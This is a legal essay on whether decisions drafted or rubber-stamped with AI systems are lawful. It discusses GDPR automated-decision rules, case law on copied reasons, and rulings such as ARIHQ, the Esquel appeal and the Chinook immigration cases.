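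Kerr has the stronger argument about fairness. The majority's rule lets an authority benefit from its own inattention, while the person who relied on the letter bears the loss. Licence holders are mainly at risk from letters that wrongly give them good news. Suppose an officer approves a batch of AI-drafted letters without reading them, and one wrongly grants a five-year renewal. The holder signs a lease in reliance on it. Under the majority's approach, the authority could argue that nobody decided to renew the licence.

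A rubber-stamped *refusal* may still be a decision in law. Unlike the tax official, who never meant to waive the interest, an officer who clicks "approve" on a refusal means to refuse, even if only because the system proposed it. The majority did not have to say how much thought a conclusion requires. In *Carrascalao* the court treated the minister's hasty cancellations as defective decisions and set them aside. It is more sensible to treat the licensing officer's refusal the same way, because that gives the applicant something to challenge.

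A refusal that no human saw raises a harder problem. Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review*, warn that courts may lack jurisdiction over fully automated outputs under Australia's main judicial review statute, because of *Pintarich*. That reads a lot into the case. The majority asked whether anyone had exercised the power to waive interest, and thought the rulings on what counts as a reviewable decision were of little help. Some statutes, such as Australia's law on registering business names, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision. Huggins lists as an open question whether an official who relies on an automated system without an active intellectual process has failed to consider relevant matters. *Peko-Wallsend*, *Jeffs* and *Carrascalao* suggest that the official has, if they saw only the system's output.

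### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that provides safeguards. An organisation could try to avoid the article by having a person sign off on the automated decision.

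The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely someone is to repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details secret and argued that only the lender made decisions. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

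The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation of the score, since the lender did not know how it worked and the agency, which did know, would have had no duty to tell her. The ruling does not concern impartiality, and the court did not have to consider what any bank employee had been thinking.

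If nobody gave the matter any real thought, an Australian court applying *Pintarich* may conclude that there was no decision. On the same facts, a European court applying *SCHUFA* can find that the decision was made earlier in the process and that rights attach to it. If a licensing authority in Germany bought risk scores from a company and almost always refused high-risk applicants, the company's score could be treated as the decision. That would probably not happen if the authority used the score to choose which files to read first.

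### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Parliament added its own test to the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it.

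The Act does not define "meaningful", but the ICO had already addressed the idea in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider the other available information, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Routinely applying the system's output does not count as meaningful. This test covers both fettering and rubber-stamping, which the common law treats separately.

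An officer who approved a refusal without reading it would almost certainly fail the test, while one who spent 7.5 minutes on a short file, read the applicant's answer and sometimes rejected drafts would probably pass. The hardest case is an officer who reads the AI draft attentively and corrects its grammar but never opens the file. That officer is involved, but has no independent way to tell whether the draft is right. Such involvement is not meaningful under the ICO's guidance or *Jeffs*.

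Failing the test does not by itself make the refusal unlawful. The 2025 Act relaxed the old restrictions, so public bodies may now automate many significant decisions, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But the authority must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards would help the licensing applicant, who at present sees only a signature. However, they protect individuals and not companies, and they do not replace the licensing statute. If that statute requires the officer to decide, an applicant can still ask a court to quash a refusal that the officer merely signed.

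## Reasons copied from others or written by a machine

Full written reasons are usually an authority's best answer to the complaint that nobody considered the case. The licensing officer's refusal has full reasons, but the AI system wrote them. Courts dealt with borrowed reasons long before language models existed, because lawyers help tribunals draft their reasons and some judges copy from the winning side. More recently, courts in Canada, Argentina and Colombia have ruled on decisions that contained chatbot output.

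### Why it matters who writes

People often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court relied on this point in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the leading case on machine-written reasons. He cited *Smart Systems* (2008), where the Quebec Court of Appeal observed that anyone who decides cases knows how often this happens, and *Baker*, where the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that writing reasons can itself lead to a better decision.

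An officer who wrote the licensing refusal unaided would have to look up how many complaints there were and what they were about, and might notice that two of them named a different business. An officer who starts from a finished draft can catch that mistake only by choosing to open the complaints.

The losing side also relies on the reasons to decide what to challenge. Suppose the officer refused only because the system recommended refusal, and the draft reasons are about noise complaints that the officer never read. The applicant will then spend the whole challenge arguing about noise, which played no part in the officer's thinking.

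### Help from a lawyer

Decision-makers may still get help writing their reasons. In *Khan v College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario* (1992), a discipline committee had found a doctor guilty of sexual misconduct with a young child. The chairman wrote a first draft of the reasons, and the committee's lawyer revised it before the members settled the final text. The doctor argued that the lawyer's involvement made the decision invalid.

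The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed. Justice Doherty thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to write reasons in isolation, since writers consult many sources and some will influence them. The court had to ask whether the help had damaged the fairness or integrity of the process, and whether the reasons were still the committee's own.

Such help may go well beyond correcting typing errors. Mondaq's *Ontario Divisional Court issues new decision on role of independent legal counsel* describes a later ruling in which the court followed *Khan* and said it was proper, even desirable, for a committee to ask its lawyer how to explain a decision better. The lawyer in that case had told the members they were free to reject her advice. The court added that a lawyer who agrees with one party on some issues is not improperly favouring that party. By the same reasoning, an AI draft is not partisan merely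 because it accepts some of the complaints against the applicant.

An officer who decides to refuse, writes rough notes and has a language model turn them into clear prose is therefore fairly safe from challenge, provided the officer checks the result. The committee's lawyer had likewise improved a text that the chairman wrote, but in the licensing example the AI system wrote the first draft and the officer only approved it.

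### Copying from one side

Copying from a party is more worrying than taking a neutral lawyer's advice, because an advocate writes to win. *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013) concerned a boy who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found that the hospital and several people who had treated the boy's mother were liable, and awarded about $4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written arguments. The British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

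The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Chief Justice McLachlin accepted that judges have long borrowed other people's words, and she did not consider a lack of originality a defect in itself. A court should set a judgment aside only if the copying would lead a reasonable person, knowing the circumstances, to conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them impartially and independently. Canadian law presumes that judges do this unless strong evidence shows otherwise. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The court then reviewed his findings for ordinary errors and overturned the findings of liability against everyone except one doctor.

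The English Court of Appeal considered even heavier copying in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013). A trading firm had sued two clients over their losses and won. About 94% of the words in the trial judgment came from the closing submissions of the firm's barrister. The judge had evidently started from the barrister's Word file, since the judgment's electronic properties still named the barrister as its author.

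Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice", because it gave the impression that the judge had not thought the issues through for himself. The clients still lost their appeal, because the judge had dealt with their main arguments, briefly but sufficiently, in the few passages he had added.

In *LVR (WA) Pty Ltd v Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (2012), the Full Federal Court of Australia set aside a tribunal's decision in a tax dispute. The tribunal had taken much of its reasoning from the tax commissioner's submissions without saying so, and had overlooked material that was important to the taxpayers' case. The court thought the copying could support an inference that the tribunal had not done its own work, though it did not treat copying as unlawful in itself.

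### When borrowing becomes a failure to decide

In these cases, the judges looked for signs that the person who signed the reasons had considered the losing side's case. The judge in *Crinion* had answered it in a few paragraphs of his own, while the tribunal in *LVR* had missed part of it. The amount of copying did not settle any of the cases. If a judgment can be upheld when 94% of its words came from the winning side, a court is unlikely to annul a decision merely because a machine wrote most of it.

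An officer who adopts an AI draft can also leave signs of having thought about the case. Rejecting one of the draft's findings would be good evidence of this, as a similar rejection was in *Cojocaru*. So would adding a paragraph on something the applicant raised after the system had generated the draft. A minor change of wording, such as replacing "utilise" with "use", would show only that the officer had read the sentence.

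*Cojocaru* is also the ruling on copying that comes closest to the bias rule. Its reasonable person resembles the fair-minded observer, and McLachlin's test covers impartiality as well as attention. A Canadian applicant could argue that adopting an AI draft wholesale makes it *appear* that the officer did not decide impartially and independently. But the argument would have to overcome the presumption that defeated the complaint about 321 copied paragraphs. Judges may also more readily believe that a colleague copied out of haste than that the colleague had a closed mind.

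In one respect, relying on an AI draft is less fair than copying an opponent's submissions. The hospital had read the family's submissions and had a chance to answer them before the judge copied them, whereas the licensing applicant never saw the draft. A judge also knows who wrote an opponent's submissions, and so knows to read them sceptically, and the barrister who wrote them has a professional duty not to mislead the court.

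*You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post by the Canadian administrative lawyer Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, raises the problem of reasons that are both copied and machine-written. A party's lawyer might use AI to write submissions that cite invented authorities, and the decision-maker might copy them. *Cojocaru* allows the copying, but the decision would then depend on law that does not exist. The better view is that the decision-maker has made a legal error but has not delegated anything to a machine, since they may have read and weighed the submissions without knowing that AI wrote them.

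### *ARIHQ*: an award that cited invented law

In *ARIHQ*, a company called Osman that provides supported housing for adults in Montreal claimed about C$1,225,000 from the regional health authority for August 2019 to July 2022. The health authority gave its last refusal in November 2021. An agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association that represented providers like Osman, allowed 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement. The association sent one in August 2024.

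The parties chose an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. In July 2025 he held a half-day hearing on whether the claim was brought too late. A month later he ruled that it was, without considering whether the health authority owed the money. Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award.

A Quebec court cannot annul an arbitration award for an error of law, so the applicants had to find a defect in how the arbitrator made the award. Their main procedural argument was that he had delegated part of his decision to generative AI, in breach of the arbitration procedure the parties had agreed on. They also complained at first that he had violated their right to be heard, but they withdrew that complaint at the hearing, and they did not allege bias.

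Their evidence was in the award's footnotes.

| What the arbitrator cited | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article on time limits | Nobody could find it |
| A 2005 appeal about Montreal's manual workers | No such case; the citation led to a different one |
| A 2011 ruling about a directories company | No such case; the citation led to a different one |
| A 2002 appeal about a school board | No such case; the citation led to a different one |
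| An arbitration award about a Montreal hospital | A legal publisher confirmed that it did not exist |

These were the only authorities the arbitrator used to support his own legal reasoning. The real authorities in the award appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

The health authority replied that the statute did not list the use of AI as a ground for annulling an award. The Quebec Superior Court agreed that it did not, but held that a serious breach of the agreed procedure was a ground. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide their dispute. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, which an earlier appeal had explained as a way of ensuring that the award reflects their opinion and nobody else's. (The court distinguished the Canadian rulings on the Chinook visa tool, because the evidence there was that officers had made the decisions.)

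The health authority also wanted expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan thought this unnecessary in a civil case, where the applicants only had to show that he had more likely than not used it. Since every legal authority supporting the award's reasoning was invented, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

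### How far the evidence went

The invented authorities prove that the arbitrator did not check his sources. It is less certain that he let a machine decide the case. He might have read the contract, concluded that nearly three years was far more than 90 days, and only then asked a chatbot for cases to support that view. In that event he would have made the decision himself but justified it badly. Sheehan did not need to know which had happened, because he treated writing the reasons as part of the work the parties had chosen the arbitrator to do.

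Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, also read the finding as leaving open what the arbitrator did. They say the court inferred that he had either relied on an outside tool without adequate checking or not fully engaged in the reasoning, and either would be a delegation of his function.

Once the court had found a serious breach, it had to weigh how much the breach had damaged the process and affected the award. Sheehan thought the effect was probably important, since a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had looked up his cases. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because Sheehan had earlier cited a real Quebec appeal that enforced a 120-day notice clause against a building contractor. An arbitrator who looked for genuine authority could therefore have found support for the same result. But a different arbitrator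 had reached the opposite result in a dispute that raised the same question, so the outcome was not certain.

The new arbitrator may therefore reject the claim again. The annulment would still serve a purpose, because Osman would know that a person had considered its argument.

### What the ruling leaves open

Sheehan limited his ruling in paragraphs 117 to 119 of the judgment. Courts need not annul every award that contains wrong references or that an arbitrator drafted with AI. The result might be different if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue. It might also be different on an appeal, where a judge might uphold a decision that contained no error, or on judicial review, where a judge might uphold a reasonable decision, even if the decision-maker had breached the procedure. Sheehan left those questions undecided.

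He had also accepted that researchers, clerks and translators may assist a decision-maker, and that natural justice does not prevent decision-makers from consulting colleagues. He cited *Khan* for the condition that the decision-maker must remain responsible for the writing, so that nobody could think an outsider had taken control.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. The Quebec provision closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful. No appeal seems to have followed. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026), which summarised the ruling ten weeks after Sheehan gave it, mentions none.

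The agreement between the parties is central to *ARIHQ*, but parties may also agree to have an AI system decide some or all of their dispute, as Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some small two-party construction disputes argued only in writing. A party who had agreed to an AI arbitrator could hardly complain later that no human had made the decision.

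A licence applicant has made no such agreement and did not choose the licensing officer. The legislature gave the decision to that officer by statute, and the rule against unlawful delegation protects that choice. Daly sees *ARIHQ* as a simple case of this kind because the parties appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT.

### A chatbot's message in a criminal judgment

Six months before *ARIHQ*, three appeal judges in Patagonia found stronger evidence that a decision-maker had used AI, although they were less sure what he had used it for. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel reviewed the conviction of a man whom a single judge had sentenced to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars.

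The prosecution relied heavily on two reports. In one, a police officer described recordings from nearby security cameras, and in the other, an expert compared the man and his car with the images. The defence argued that both were invalid. It had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the recordings, and the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date the defence had been given. The trial judge rejected these arguments in part IV of his judgment. The line above part IV read, in Spanish, "Here is part IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

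The defence had not complained about AI in its appeal. The appeal judges noticed the sentence in the judgment while considering the defence's other arguments. They unanimously annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, but each gave separate reasons.

Judge Estefanía thought the judge had probably delegated the decision. She connected this with the constitutional guarantee of a "natural judge", which entitles an accused person to a court that the law established beforehand. She also found it odd that the judge wrote, at the end of part IV, that he had accepted the evidence for the assessment on the following pages. It looked as if he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid.

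Judge Zacchino was more cautious about delegation. The province's rules allow judges to use generative AI for drafts, so the stray sentence alone did not invalidate the judgment. But he could not tell whether the judge had used a chatbot to tidy his own text or had let it devise the legal answer. Removing the citations made this harder to determine, since nobody could trace the reasoning to its sources. He also pointed out that Part IV wrongly described the recordings as evidence that the court had watched, although the prosecution had never played them at the trial.

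Judge Dal Verme held that reasons of unknown origin were no better than a bare assertion. He tried to save the conviction by checking whether the trial judge had explained himself when announcing the verdict aloud, but the trial judge had said only that he found the evidence valid. Dal Verme left the province's highest court, which supervises judges, to decide whether the trial judge had made a forbidden delegation.

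The ground all three judges shared was defective reasoning, and only Estefanía found delegation probable. None of them found the trial judge biased. Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had information about the accused's earlier convictions for property offences, and whether this might have skewed its answer about the evidence. In a common-law court, that question could support a complaint of extraneous information. Dal Verme used it to explain why the parties needed to know what the trial judge had typed.

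There was reason to annul the conviction, though this may seem harsh if the judge had written part IV himself and asked only for a smoother version. The accused faced prison, and the two reports that part IV declared valid were central to the case against him. He had a right to have an appeal court fully review the reasons for his conviction, and that review means little if nobody can tell whose reasons they are.

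### A judge who published his questions

The Colombian Constitutional Court reached a more favourable conclusion in judgment T-323 of 2024. In January 2023, a labour judge in Cartagena had to decide whether an autistic boy's health insurer could charge fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether a claim like this should succeed, and put the questions and answers in his judgment. He ruled in the boy's favour, as the lower court had.

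Colombia's Constitutional Court held that the judge had not violated due process. It accepted that he had reached and justified his decision before he turned to ChatGPT, so the chatbot had not replaced him. The court said that judges who use such tools in future must be open about it, verify the output, protect personal data and not let the system take the place of human reasoning. It also told the body that administers the country's judiciary to issue guidelines.

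It mattered a great deal in this ruling that the judge formed his view before asking ChatGPT whether the claim should succeed. That is the riskiest question a judge could ask a chatbot, because the answer is a recommendation. If he had asked it earlier, the other side could have argued that he decided under its influence. He also published the exchange, so anyone could compare his legal reasoning with ChatGPT's answers. The appeal judges in Esquel could not make such a comparison.

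The licensing officer would do badly by this standard. The AI system produced the refusal and its reasons before the officer had reached any conclusion, and the applicant does not know this. An office could follow the Colombian sequence by requiring officers to record a result and their main grounds before they open the draft.

### Should AI write reasons at all?

Daly, who is optimistic about AI in public administration, has suggested that a language model could help decision-makers give reasons that are "even more justified, transparent and intelligible" than those they could write alone. Many applicants would benefit. An officer with a heavy caseload may write only two lines stating that the complaints were serious. A language model could help that officer explain which complaints mattered and why the applicant's answer did not outweigh them. Daly also warned that a lazy decision-maker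 might use the system to make the decision, which in his view seems to have happened in *ARIHQ*.

In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Sara Blake (2026), who wrote a standard book on Canadian administrative law, argues that decision-makers should keep AI out of their reasons altogether. She interprets *ARIHQ* as barring them from delegating the writing of reasons to AI, just as they may not delegate it to parties, lawyers or tribunal staff. She accepts that the court did not decide whether AI might write insignificant parts.

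Blake's interpretation has support in the judgment, since Sheehan wrote that the parties' chosen arbitrator must draft the decision without delegating the task to others. But it is stricter than the judgment as a whole. Sheehan followed *Khan* in allowing outsiders to take part in the drafting, and he expressly said that using AI as a drafting tool would not always lead to annulment.

Blake also repeats five risks that Sheehan listed, and they do not all justify a ban. Decision-makers can deal with invented authorities by looking them up. The claim that AI follows rigid programmed logic, and so cannot exercise discretion, describes a rule-based program much better than a language model, whose answers can vary with the wording of a question. Bias from training data is a concern, but it is statistical bias, and it matters less if the model only rewords what the officer has decided. The risk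 to confidentiality depends on the tool. Some public chatbots may reuse what people type into them, but an authority can buy a system that does not.

The remaining risk is that the public will lose confidence in decisions that seem to come from a machine. Checking the text does not remove this risk, so it is harder to dismiss. A person who has lost a licence may more readily accept a clumsy explanation from someone who clearly read the file than a fluent one that a machine may have written.

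Daly has the better account of the law, since neither *Khan* nor *ARIHQ* forbids help with the writing. Blake's advice still makes sense for her clients, who exercise these powers, because an officer who writes the reasons personally never has to show that the decision came before the draft. Daly's own practice suggests a middle course. He finished his post on *ARIHQ* before asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude for comments, and printed its flattering reply at the end.

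### Polished reasons and an absent decision-maker

In *ARIHQ* and Esquel, mistakes that a slightly more careful person would have avoided revealed the use of AI. Estefanía admitted that the appeal judges would never have discovered the trial judge's use of AI without the stray sentence. Schafler and colleagues suspect that nobody would have found out if the arbitrator's system had invented nothing and he had issued its work as his award. They expect this problem to grow as invented citations disappear. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors.

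Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge who sat in *Crinion*, remarked that information technology had made copying "seductively easy" and also embarrassingly easy to prove. Copying from a language model is also easy, but it is not easy to prove. The clients' lawyers in *Crinion* could compare the judgment with the barrister's submissions, but an applicant who receives machine-written reasons has no original to compare them with.

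A decision-maker who has not considered a case has always been able to sign good reasons written by someone else, as when a minister signs a civil servant's draft. But someone in the department had at least studied the file, and writing detailed reasons took too long for most offices to do it in every case. A language model can write detailed reasons for each of forty refusals in a morning without anyone having considered any of them.

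An AI system can also remove the gaps that courts look for in reasons. The tribunal in *LVR* was caught out because it had missed something important to the taxpayers. Suppose the licensing office runs its system again after the applicant's answer arrives, and the new draft addresses every point in it. A judge who reads the refusal will see a thorough reply to the applicant's case, whether or not the officer has read the answer.

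Canadian judicial review is especially exposed to this. When judges ask whether a decision was reasonable, they usually start with the written reasons and look for justification, transparency and intelligibility, the same qualities that Daly hopes AI will improve. A system that reliably produces reasons with these qualities will help careless officers survive a challenge as well as helping conscientious officers explain themselves. Sheehan's comment that a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a procedural breach adds to the danger. That comment should not be applied to an officer who never decided at all, because sound reasons cannot replace a decision by the person required by statute to make it.

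The bias rule does not help applicants much when reasons are copied or machine-written, even though they only have to show an appearance of bias. Polished reasons make the officer look attentive and fair, so the fair-minded observer has nothing to be suspicious about unless the applicant learns how the office produced them.

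## Proving how a draft was used

Suppose the licensing applicant correctly suspects that an AI system wrote the refusal before their answer arrived and that the officer never opened the answer. The applicant's lawyer has to show a court what happened before the officer signed, whichever ground they choose, and the authority holds nearly all the evidence.

Courts also presume that officials did their job. In *Mehrara v Canada*, a case about a refused study permit, Canada's Federal Court (2024) would not drop the presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, because officers would otherwise have to list and analyse every document. Justice Battista thought the presumption should be easy enough to overcome when the evidence was important, since a court can see from the reasons whether the officer dealt with it. The reasons can show this if the officer wrote them, but an AI draft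 may discuss a document that the officer never opened.

The draft may never reach the court. Judges on judicial review normally work from the official record, the material that was before the decision-maker, and an office may treat an AI draft as a working paper and leave it out. If the software overwrites the draft when the officer edits it, the record will contain the complaints, the answer and the refusal, but nothing to show that the refusal was drafted before the answer arrived.

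### Deliberative secrecy

Deliberative secrecy usually keeps private what decision-makers say to each other and write down while reaching a decision. It lets them test ideas frankly and stops the losing side from rearguing the case by questioning them. Canadian tribunals have less of this protection than judges do.

The leading exception comes from *Tremblay v Quebec (Commission des affaires sociales)*, a 1992 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. Tremblay, who was on social assistance, wanted the government to pay for dressings and bandages, and two members of an appeal commission drafted a decision in her favour. The commission's president disagreed with the draft. After a meeting of the commission's members, one of the two changed her mind, and the president broke the tie against Tremblay. The court allowed her lawyer to question the commission's secretary because the questions concerned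 the procedure for reviewing drafts, not what any member thought of the case. It held that secrecy must give way when a party has valid reasons to believe that the procedure breached natural justice. Tremblay won, partly because the president had given his opinion before he cast the deciding vote, which created an appearance of bias.

*Ellis-Don v Ontario (Labour Relations Board)* (2001) shows how little the exception may help. A panel of the labour board drafted a decision dismissing a union's grievance against Ellis-Don, a construction company, but ruled for the union after a meeting of the full board. The company obtained the draft and argued that the full board had improperly reopened the facts. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the challenge because the company had no evidence of this and the court presumed that the board had followed its rules. A statute also protected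 the board's members and staff from having to testify. Justice LeBel acknowledged that secrecy makes this kind of challenge hard to build.

Under *Tremblay*, the licensing applicant's lawyer could ask the authority's systems manager when the system generates a draft and whether an officer can approve it without opening the file. Asking the officer whether the draft was persuasive would come much closer to the secret deliberations. Obtaining the draft would not be enough to prove how the officer used it. Ellis-Don had a draft with the opposite result to the final decision and still lost. The licensing draft would match the refusal, but it would also match if the officer had checked it and agreed.

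The law is unsettled on whether secrecy covers an officer's exchanges with a chatbot. An officer who types "is this answer convincing?" is thinking aloud, much as a judge might with a clerk, and a court could well protect that. But a draft that the system generates before any officer has looked at the file does not record anyone's deliberations, so there is much less reason to keep it secret.

The grounds an applicant pleads can affect which documents the authority must disclose. Canada's federal courts determine relevance from the application for review, and the Federal Court of Appeal accepted in *Jewish National Fund* (2025) that disclosure may be wider when the applicant alleges apprehended bias or unfair procedure. Applicants therefore have a practical reason to plead bias, provided their lawyer has some basis for it.

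### Refusals processed with Chinook

Canadian judges have considered these problems mostly in cases about Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool that visa officers have used since 2018. It displays information from the immigration department's main case system in columns and offers ready-made refusal reasons that officers can adapt. According to Karas and Asadi (2026) in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department says that Chinook contains no AI for decision-making and does not recommend results. The licensing system does far more, but the Chinook cases show what proof a court may demand.

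In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed a visa officer's refusal to give an Iranian businessman a work permit to start an elevator company. The officer, based in Ankara, refused partly because the business plan forecast first-year profits of more than $540,000 without any evidence of clients. The businessman argued that AI had made the decision. Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* reports that nobody explained to the court how the Chinook software worked and that the government did not rebut the businessman's claims about it. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but thought this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review that decision. To hold otherwise, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He also found nothing to support a suggestion of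 apprehended bias, but did not discuss whether the software had anything to do with that suggestion.

Brown's phrase goes too far, because natural justice is largely about process. In *Baker*, a junior officer's notes tainted a senior officer's refusal. Brown's finding that an officer had decided was enough to reject Haghshenas's argument, but an applicant who alleges rubber-stamping is asking the court to examine whether the officer decided anything.

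A few months later, in *Raja* (2023), another work permit applicant argued that Chinook let officers generate notes on many applications in a fraction of the usual time. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had led the officer to miss a key consideration or had denied him a hearing. Justice Ahmed said the applicant had been free to show how Chinook made the assessment of his own case unfair. Prehar read this as an invitation to bring better evidence.

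Two applicants succeeded that same summer by attacking the officers' reasons. In *Safarian*, the refusal of a study permit consisted largely of stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond found the reasons illogical, though he did not object to stock sentences as such. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to a student's detailed explanation of her study plan. Grammond could decide the case without knowing whether Chinook was to blame, but he warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

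Later applicants who relied on suspicion lost. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman pointed out that the officer had refused her whole family quickly and in similar words. The court replied that the relatives had filed the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the applicant could not show that the officer had used Chinook, and the court said that its use raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness "without clear evidence". The judges were probably tired of a general argument that nobody had supported with facts, though Mondaq suggests that a new standard of proof may be developing. The ordinary civil standard, which Justice Sheehan applied in *ARIHQ*, requires only that a fact be more likely than not.

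Sheehan distinguished the Chinook cases because there was evidence that officers had made the decisions. In *ARIHQ*, by contrast, the invented authorities supplied the missing evidence linking the tool to the error.

### *Mehrara* and the deleted spreadsheets

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer, had run a production business that closed during the pandemic, and wanted to study management in Canada so she could run another. The officer did not see how the course made sense for her career. Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explain​ed why these doubts outweighed a detailed study plan.

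She won without proving anything about Chinook, although her lawyers tried to. They filed an affidavit by William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches automation, which ran to 1,105 pages including exhibits. Battista admitted it but ignored the parts that argued the case. The lawyers also calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. Battista found that this calculation rested on untested assumptions, and called the claim of fettered discretion "speculative".

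Her lawyers then complained that the record was incomplete, because every day the department deletes the material Chinook generates. They had not asked for an order to produce it, since there was nothing left to produce. Battista thought they should still have asked for one, but he considered each type of missing material anyway.

Battista compared the working notes to sticky notes that the officer's final reasons had replaced, and he thought an officer's passing thoughts were barely relevant to whether those reasons were adequate. The spreadsheets only organised information that existed elsewhere. The risk indicators were more serious. They warn officers about patterns that the department associates with problems such as fraud. Another tool searches past applications for such patterns, and Battista accepted that its results could raise concerns about bias if they reached Chinook in a problematic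 form. But the case notes showed no indicator for Mehrara, and the officer said under cross-examination that she did not know what the indicators were.

He ended by warning that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when a file contains risk indicators, because officials cannot justify their use of public power if nobody has a basic understanding of how they used it.

A person is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a refusal, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which connects the ruling with deliberative secrecy. It reads the ruling as requiring the department to give details only if the reasons suggest that officials used a tool in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. Applicants therefore need evidence of misuse to obtain the documents that would prove it. The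 post recommends that critics turn to access-to-information requests and law reform instead.

The licensing applicant could still use *Mehrara* to argue for disclosure. Battista refused disclosure partly because Chinook, in its current form, did not rework or characterise the evidence, whereas a system that drafts findings does both. The applicant should also make the AI draft central to the case from the start, because Mehrara's original application was mainly about the officer's reasons, which helped make the Chinook material irrelevant.

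### Two refusals from 2026

In February 2026 the same department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a researcher in the immunology of ageing at McMaster University. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to have done. In a disclaimer in the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI and said an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how any human could have read that description and thought it fitted her. The department agreed to reopen the file, so no court had to rule.

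She would have had a strong case. The officer relied on duties that were not in her application, so a court could have found that the officer had failed to consider it. She would not have needed to prove that the AI system invented the duties. Nothing in the letter suggested that the officer was partial.

A court decided *Horvath v Canada* on 3 November 2026. Dezso Horvath, a former police officer from Hungary, had received asylum in 2016. A refugee tribunal cancelled his status over a conviction for harassing a former partner, which he said the Hungarian police had fabricated. The tribunal had to decide whether harassment was a serious crime, and quoted a Federal Court ruling as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. The ruling does not appear to exist. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) recounts that the government's lawyer had noticed the problem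 and put it down to a typing error.

This quotation undermined the decision because it seemed to settle the main question, and Justice Grant did not know where it had come from or what part it had played in the tribunal's thinking. He would not have worried about a missing reference or a fair paraphrase of real case law. The tribunal had also made other mistakes, such as ignoring the actual sentence of 180 hours of community work, and Grant sent the case to a different decision-maker.

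Nobody argued that the tribunal had used AI. Horvath's lawyer told Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, that he suspected carelessness with a large pile of case law, and the tribunal's parent body said that it instructs members not to use AI in their decisions. Members may not have obeyed that instruction, but Grant did not need to decide whether AI was used. A judge reviewing a public decision can find it unreasonable without finding a fault in the procedure, which Sheehan needed in *ARIHQ*. If the refusal relied on a case that did not exist, the licensing applicant would be wise to follow Horvath and challenge it without arguing that AI was used.

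No Canadian court appears to have ruled yet on an immigration refusal that officials admitted preparing with generative AI.

### What the traces show

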